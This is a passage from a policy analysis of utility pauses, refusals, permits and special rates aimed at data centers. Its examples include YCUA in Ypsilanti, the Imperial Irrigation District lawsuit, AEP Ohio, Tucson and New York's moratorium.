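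The district relied on Regulation 21, an existing rule for small parcels that bars new connections within 300 feet of a city's drinking water supply. It did not cite a shortage. It told the developer to ask the nearby City of Imperial for water, but the city had already withdrawn from a deal to supply the project with recycled wastewater and was suing to stop the project.

The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued the district on June 5. It argues that the rule does not apply to untreated water for industrial cooling and that its land already has a right to service. Its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* also describes the company as a beneficial owner of the district's water rights because it controls land in the service area. The company has leased a 160-acre farm that uses about as much water as the data center would and has offered to stop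 irrigating it, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026).

The request was for less than 0.03% of the district's yearly entitlement, so a shortage would have been hard to prove. The district used an existing rule, so it did not appear to be inventing one for the project. However, the rule still has to apply to the request, and the developer has a plausible argument that a rule about drinking water should not determine who gets river water for cooling.

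The case was still open in early August, and the refusal had left the project without a water supply. The developer sued within five weeks of the refusal, whereas no data center developer appears to have sued YCUA in the seven months after its vote. A refusal gives the applicant a final decision to challenge, while an applicant facing a pause can hope it will end.

### Was Ypsilanti first?

YCUA's ban was probably the first by a Michigan water or sewer utility. Bridge Michigan describes YCUA as "believed to be the first" in the state to demand more time to study data centers' effects on wastewater and pipes. Many Michigan communities had already paused data centers, but they did so through their land-use powers. No earlier pause by a water or sewer utility in the state is known.

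Whether YCUA was the first in the country to take such a step depends on how narrowly the step is defined. The electric utility AEP Ohio had paused service to data centers three years earlier, and Tucson had restricted large water users the previous August. In late 2025, the cities of Imperial and El Centro also backed out of agreements to supply one data center with recycled water.

Southern Nevada's water authority supported a moratorium on evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The moratorium took effect in 2023, and a data center can still connect if it uses another cooling method.

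YCUA may still have been the first American water and sewer utility to suspend service to data centers as a group while it studied its capacity. That is hard to prove because the country has tens of thousands of water systems, and a small one could have adopted a similar pause without much notice.

Few other utilities seem to have followed Ypsilanti's example. In May 2026 the board of the Nye County Water District in Nevada voted 5-0 to ask the county for a data center moratorium in the Pahrump Valley, but the request is not binding (Solis, 2026, *Nye County water board pushes data center moratorium*). The same month, Escobar, who represents El Paso, Texas, in Congress, asked the board of the city's water utility to adopt safeguards (Escobar, 2026, *Letter to PSB*).

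The Great Lakes Water Authority, which sells YCUA its water, told Bridge Michigan it was not considering a similar pause. Action Network's letter-writing campaign *Urge Great Lakes Water Authority, South Huron Valley Utility Authority* calls for a 12-month ban by both utilities and Van Buren Township's water and sewer department. It objects to their willingness to serve a Google data center in the township.

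The regional authority's position limits what YCUA can achieve alone. A developer that YCUA turns away could build in a neighboring community and buy water from the same regional source. YCUA's sewage plant would have less to treat if that community sent its sewage elsewhere, but regional demand for water would be just as high.

### Pauses through land-use and state permits

State and local governments can pause data centers without involving a utility. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. For up to a year, state officials will not issue certain environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. The state will use the time to study energy, water, pollution and noise, and to review its rules on taking water from rivers and wells. Hochul signed the order instead of a bill with a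 stricter 20-megawatt threshold, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

A local zoning pause can address a much wider range of objections than a utility's pause can, and it can also stop a developer that has its own water. But it can be useless against a developer that is exempt from local zoning, such as the University of Michigan.

Courts have responded differently to these pauses. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the village of Lordstown consider a data center plan that a developer had submitted days before the village banned new ones, according to Law360's *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*. In California, a judge was more doubtful about Imperial County's emergency freeze on data centers, which the county extended from 45 days to about ten and a half months. Western Water reported that at a July hearing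 he pressed the county to identify an immediate threat to residents, and the county's lawyer answered that the freeze was meant to find out what the harms were. YCUA makes much the same argument, although it did not declare an emergency.

### Which tool suits which problem

| Tool and example | What prompted it | Who it covers | How long it lasts | Effect on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: YCUA's resolution | Two proposed data centers and an old sewer plan | Four types of data center | At least 12 months from April 2026 | No connections so far |
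| Pause: AEP Ohio's halt on agreements | Requests for 30,000 megawatts | New data centers in central Ohio | March 2023 to July 2025, when the regulator ended it | Delayed new contracts but not existing ones |
| Connection tests: Irish regulator's instructions | Strain on Dublin's grid | New data centers | From 2021, with a new policy in 2025 | Blocked most new Dublin applicants while existing sites grew |
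| Special rate: AEP Ohio's tariff | Risk that other customers would pay for unused lines | New data centers over 25 megawatts | Contracts of up to 12 years | Developers signed for 43% of the power they had asked AEP Ohio to study |
| Permit: Tucson's ordinance | Dispute over Project Blue | Any new user of about 246,000 gallons a day or more | Permanent | Unclear, since Project Blue had already lost access to city water |
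| Refusal: Imperial Irrigation District's denial | One application | One developer | Until a court or the district changes it | Left the project without water but not abandoned |

A utility that does not know its capacity is right to pause new service, provided the pause has an end date. YCUA did not fully know its capacity, so its pause was defensible, even if the first published figures suggest it had room for both projects. AEP Ohio used its pause to prepare the rules that would replace it. YCUA's resolution orders studies but no new rules. The board could correct that now by asking staff to draft a large-user permit and a minimum payment requirement while the consultants work.

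Once a utility knows it has a shortage, a limit is more useful than more study. A permit like Tucson's works best because it covers every large customer and lets the utility hold each one to the amount it approved. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for opponents of data centers, warns that rules based on resource use may draw opposition from manufacturers and fail to stop efficient data centers. The first is a real drawback, but the second isn't one for a water utility, which has no reason to stop a building that needs little water. If a single applicant would still need more than the system can supply, the utility should refuse the application and publish the figures.

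Minimum payments are the best way to address unfair costs, and with them the utility doesn't have to judge whether the project should be built. They don't add capacity, so a utility whose plant is full would also need a limit.

None of these tools suits a community that objects to the facility itself. Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, and the developer found a design that needed hardly any. Zoning, a referendum or a state law can address the objection directly. In Augusta Township, for example, voters rejected the Thor rezoning. Ypsilanti Township cannot use zoning or a referendum against the university, and even a permanent refusal of water would not resolve its objection to nuclear weapons research, because the university could still try to build without YCUA.
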